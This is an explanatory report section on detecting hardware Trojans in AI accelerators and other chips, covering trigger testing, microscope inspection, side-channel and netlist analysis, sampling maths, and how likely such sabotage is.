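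The operator could then run the failing computation on other chips of the same model. If 1% of them have the same fault and the computation triggers it every time, testing 300 randomly chosen chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one more, and would take five GPU-hours at one minute per chip. The test works only if the operator has captured the full trigger, including any earlier instructions or temperature that the fault needs. Testing chips from several production batches and, if possible, from another customer could help show whether the fault came from the common design, one factory run or a particular delivery.

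## Hardware security research: tests and inspections built to find planted faults

An operator can compare a suspicious chip's outputs with those of other chips, but that won't show whether somebody added circuitry on purpose. Hardware security researchers have developed methods to detect such circuitry, known as a hardware Trojan. They search for the input that would activate it, measure its electrical effects, look for it in the design files, or take the chip apart and inspect it under a microscope.

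### Triggers and payloads

Besides its trigger, a hardware Trojan has a payload, the part of the circuit that does the damage once the Trojan is active, for example by flipping an output bit. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a design with 150 wires that each nearly always carry the same value. A saboteur picks four of these wires as the trigger, so the Trojan becomes active only when all four carry their unusual values at once. The tester doesn't know which four wires the saboteur picked, and there are about 20 million possible combinations.

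Suppose each wire takes its unusual value on one random input in 1,000, independently of the others. All four then do so at once on only one input in a trillion. An ordinary functional test, which checks whether the chip carries out its normal operations correctly, might put each of the 150 wires into its unusual value thousands of times. That would expose most defects in a single wire, but the test might never produce the combination that activates the Trojan.

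*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) and *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) report planting working Trojans in machine-learning accelerators, and normal checks did not reveal them.

### How long random testing takes

The simplest way to look for a trigger is to try random inputs. If the trigger is one particular number of *b* bits, a random input matches it with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>, so the search takes 2<sup>*b*</sup> inputs on average. If *m* devices have the same fault and each tries *r* inputs per second, the average time until one of them finds the trigger is

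$$T=\frac{2^b}{m\,r}$$

The table uses an invented rate of a million inputs per second:

| Length of the trigger | One device | 100,000 devices with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 72 minutes | 0.04 seconds |
| 48 bits | 9 years | 47 minutes |
| 64 bits | 585,000 years | 6 years |
| 80 bits | 38 billion years | 380,000 years |

By the 3/*p* rule, a 95% chance of success takes about three times as long. The six-year figure for a 64-bit trigger also holds only if the whole fleet does nothing but test. If every chip has the fault, the correct answers have to come from a different design.

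A large fleet helps only if many of its chips have the fault. If all 100,000 devices share it, a test on any of them can find the same trigger, and one success reveals the problem. If only 1% have it, tests on the other 99% reveal nothing, and the search for a 64-bit trigger takes about 585 years. If just one chip has it, only tests on that chip count, so the search takes 585,000 years however large the fleet is.

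### Red Team vs. Blue Team

Inspecting a chip under a microscope doesn't require finding a Trojan's trigger, because the Trojan's circuitry is there even while it is inactive. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on four real chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and had a factory make them. The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos, as the red team, altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). A chip contains hundreds of thousands of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each carry out a logical operation, with filler cells in the gaps. Moos made ten changes to each file, so each chip appeared to have four logic cells where the design showed only filler, and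 six logic cells of the wrong type. In total, the blue team had to find 40 differences among 3.4 million cells.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope, and software aligned the images with the design file. Where the file showed filler, the software checked for vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots in logic cells. It compared each logic cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

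| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 517 cells that matched the design, so only about 7% of its alarms were correct. The alarms are still useful because an engineer can re-examine 554 cells but not 3.4 million. Dust and debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, and cleaner working conditions could prevent some of these errors.

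It was unclear whether the three misses came from poor images or from cells that really look alike. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images using only the positions of the bright dots. This method found all 24 replaced cells, but it raised over 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip, where it often mistook bright spots in the images for vias.

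But they also found pairs of cells with different functions and identical dot patterns. The 28 nm chip's cell library, the catalogue of cells available to its designers, had five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. In most of the pairs, one cell is the logical opposite of the other. Moos had chosen his replacements at random, but a saboteur who knew how the inspection worked would choose a lookalike. The inspection could then miss nearly all of the saboteur's changes, even though it caught 37 out of 40 in the test.

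Designers can avoid this weakness by not using the lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues tried this with a 28 nm processor design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A saboteur can still insert an excluded cell, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces.

Inspecting an AI accelerator would be much harder. Imaging less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need over three years to image 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large AI chip. Faster microscopes exist, but AI chips also have features much smaller than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as features shrink, although they had only one cell library at 28 nm and none at smaller sizes.

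The comparison also assumes that the design file contains no Trojan. If the designer added one, the file and the chip both contain it, so they match. This is a serious gap, since Rekhi and colleagues rank the designer as the strongest adversary in the supply chain.

### Choosing inputs more carefully

Inspection destroys the chip, so researchers have also looked for better ways to activate a Trojan in a working one. Gohil and colleagues start from a Trojan-free netlist, which lists a chip's logic gates and the wires between them. Their software simulates the design to find wires that rarely change value, then works out which of them can take their rare values at the same time. A program that learns by trial and error assembles large sets of compatible wires, and a solver calculates one test input for each set.

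This saves time because one input can test many possible triggers. On a simple processor, the program found sets of about 50 compatible wires. An input that puts all 50 into their unusual states covers 230,300 combinations of four wires.

The resulting tests activated 95.75% of the triggers in the evaluation and needed 169 times fewer inputs than earlier methods. One older method activated only 0.2% of triggers on the same kind of processor. But all the triggers consisted of rarely changing wires, as the method assumes, so the tests might miss other kinds of trigger. The tests also require direct access to the chip's internal memory elements, which a manufacturer has but a customer usually doesn't.

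In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) developed a way for customers to test a purchased processor without seeing its design. They find events that rarely happen inside an open-source processor that uses the same instructions, and a language model writes programs to cause those events. The customer can then run the programs on the purchased chip. When the team took events from one open-source processor and ran the programs on two others, the programs triggered over 80% of the rarest 5% of events.

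This is promising for ordinary processors, but a trigger that needs several rare events at once would be harder to reach. For an AI accelerator, the operator would also need an open design similar enough to have the same rare events, and such a design may not exist.

### Comparing electrical measurements

A Trojan's extra circuitry draws a little power, slows some signals and changes the chip's electromagnetic field, sometimes even while the Trojan is inactive. Engineers can measure these side channels without damaging the chip and compare them with those of "golden" chips, which they know to be free of Trojans.

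The main difficulty is that healthy chips also differ, because no factory makes them perfectly uniform. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) warns that this variation can hide a small Trojan even when golden chips are available. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Trojan raises power use by 0.1%, while the power use of healthy chips varies with a standard deviation of 5%. Measuring one chip would not reveal the Trojan. Even if every chip in a delivery had it, the operator would have to measure about 45,000 of them and 45,000 golden chips for the difference in average power use to reach three standard errors. An innocent difference between two production runs could still easily be larger than 0.1%.

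One solution is self-referencing, which compares measurements from the same chip, for instance from two regions that should behave alike. This removes the need for golden chips and most of the effect of variation between chips, but it could miss a Trojan that affects both regions equally. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most electromagnetic methods still need golden chips or labelled examples. Side-channel tests work better with inputs likely to activate the trigger, because an active Trojan is easier to measure.

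### Searching the design files

If the Trojan is already in the design, engineers can look for it before the factory makes any chips. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to classify each wire in a netlist as part of a Trojan or not, based on the types of gates near the wire and how they connect. A second program checks which features influenced each classification and reverses some decisions that look doubtful. The method needs the netlist and labelled examples of Trojans, but no golden chip.

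Across 16 test circuits, SALTY correctly identified an average of 98.47% of the Trojan wires and 98.14% of the ordinary ones. It flagged at least 88.9% of the Trojan wires in every circuit, so it found at least part of every Trojan. The researchers kept other versions of each test circuit out of the training data, which makes the result more convincing.

False alarms are a bigger problem in large designs. Half of the 16 circuits were versions of one small communications circuit, on which SALTY wrongly flagged 3.7% of the ordinary wires. On the other eight it wrongly flagged only 0.06%, but that rate would still produce 60,000 false alarms in a design with 100 million wires. The Trojans came from a public collection, so a saboteur could test a new Trojan against a detector trained on the same examples.

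SALTY can't find changes made after the design is finished, which microscope inspection looks for. A company could use SALTY to check the design and then a microscope to compare the chips with it. The company could also try to leave less room for a Trojan in the layout, but this alone is unlikely to be enough. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process against three experts, and even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses.

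### Comparison with screening for silent data corruption

The fleet tests at companies such as Meta and Google are the cheapest of these methods for an operator, because they use machines it already has and need no design data.

| Method | Reference it needs | Destroys the chip? | What it can cover | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC screening | Correct answers or a healthy second device | No | The whole fleet, repeatedly | Machine time |
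| Targeted logic testing | Trojan-free netlist, or a similar open design | No | Every chip the tester can access | Preparing the tests |
| Side-channel comparison | Usually golden chips | No | Chips measured one at a time | Equipment and staff |
| Design-file analysis | Netlist and labelled examples | No | The design, not individual chips | Reviewing alarms |
| Microscope inspection | Trusted design file | Yes | A small sample | Laboratory work and lost chips |

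SDC screening can check every chip, but it finds a Trojan only if something activates it. Microscope inspection can find a Trojan that hasn't been activated, though only a few chips can be checked this way. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical and functional tests for high-security chips. They also recommend adding inspection, which is more expensive, because a sufficiently rare trigger can escape any realistic set of tests.

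AI companies that buy their chips would also have trouble getting references to compare them against. The vendor normally has the netlist and the layout, so the company would depend on the vendor's cooperation and honesty. A company that designs its own accelerators is in a better position, at least against a factory that alters them.

### How many chips to inspect

Because inspection destroys chips, the operator has to choose a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain a modification and the inspection always recognises it, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one modified chip is

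$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-f)^n$$

This is the detection formula for repeated tests, with *f* in place of the occurrence rate. If every chip contains the modification, one inspection is enough. For a 95% chance of finding it, the operator must inspect 29 chips if 10% are modified, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, destroying 299 chips would cost about $9 million, not counting laboratory work. If only one chip in a fleet of 100,000 were modified, the operator would have to destroy 95,000 for the same chance of finding it.

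The operator should choose the sample after delivery, since a supplier who knew which chips would be inspected could leave those unaltered. Inspecting more chips helps only if the method can detect the modification. If all the chips are modified and an inspection has an independent 50% chance of detecting the modification in each one, inspecting five is enough for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But if the modification is a lookalike cell, the inspection will miss it in all five chips for the same reason.

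### How likely planted faults are

Publicly confirmed cases of planted faults in commercial chips are so rare that the threat may be overstated. According to Puschner and colleagues, the US Department of Defense was the first to discuss hardware Trojans publicly, in 2005. About two decades later, researchers still test their detection methods on Trojans or substitutes that other researchers made.

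There are also practical reasons to doubt that such sabotage is common. A saboteur has to alter the chip long before anyone knows which models it will train, and might achieve the same aim more easily through software. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their attack would require significant capabilities, but consider it realistic for states and multinational corporations.

However, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence against planted faults if people would rarely confirm a real one. Suppose the world's AI chips contain either no planted faults or exactly five, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. If each fault had a 50% chance of becoming publicly known, all five would stay secret only 3% of the time, so the lack of known cases would reduce the probability that they exist from 50% to 3%. If each had only a 2% chance, all five would stay secret 90% of the time,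 and the probability would fall only to about 47%.

The second case is probably more realistic, because all four steps to exposure would have to succeed and the company would then have to publish its findings.

This reply weakens the objection but gives no reason to think that planted faults exist. For now, estimates of the threat depend mostly on judgments about who has the motive, access and skill to plant them. Published inspections of randomly chosen AI chips would provide better evidence. If 299 chips from one production run all matched a trusted design, fewer than 1% of the chips in that run would probably contain a modification that the inspection could detect.
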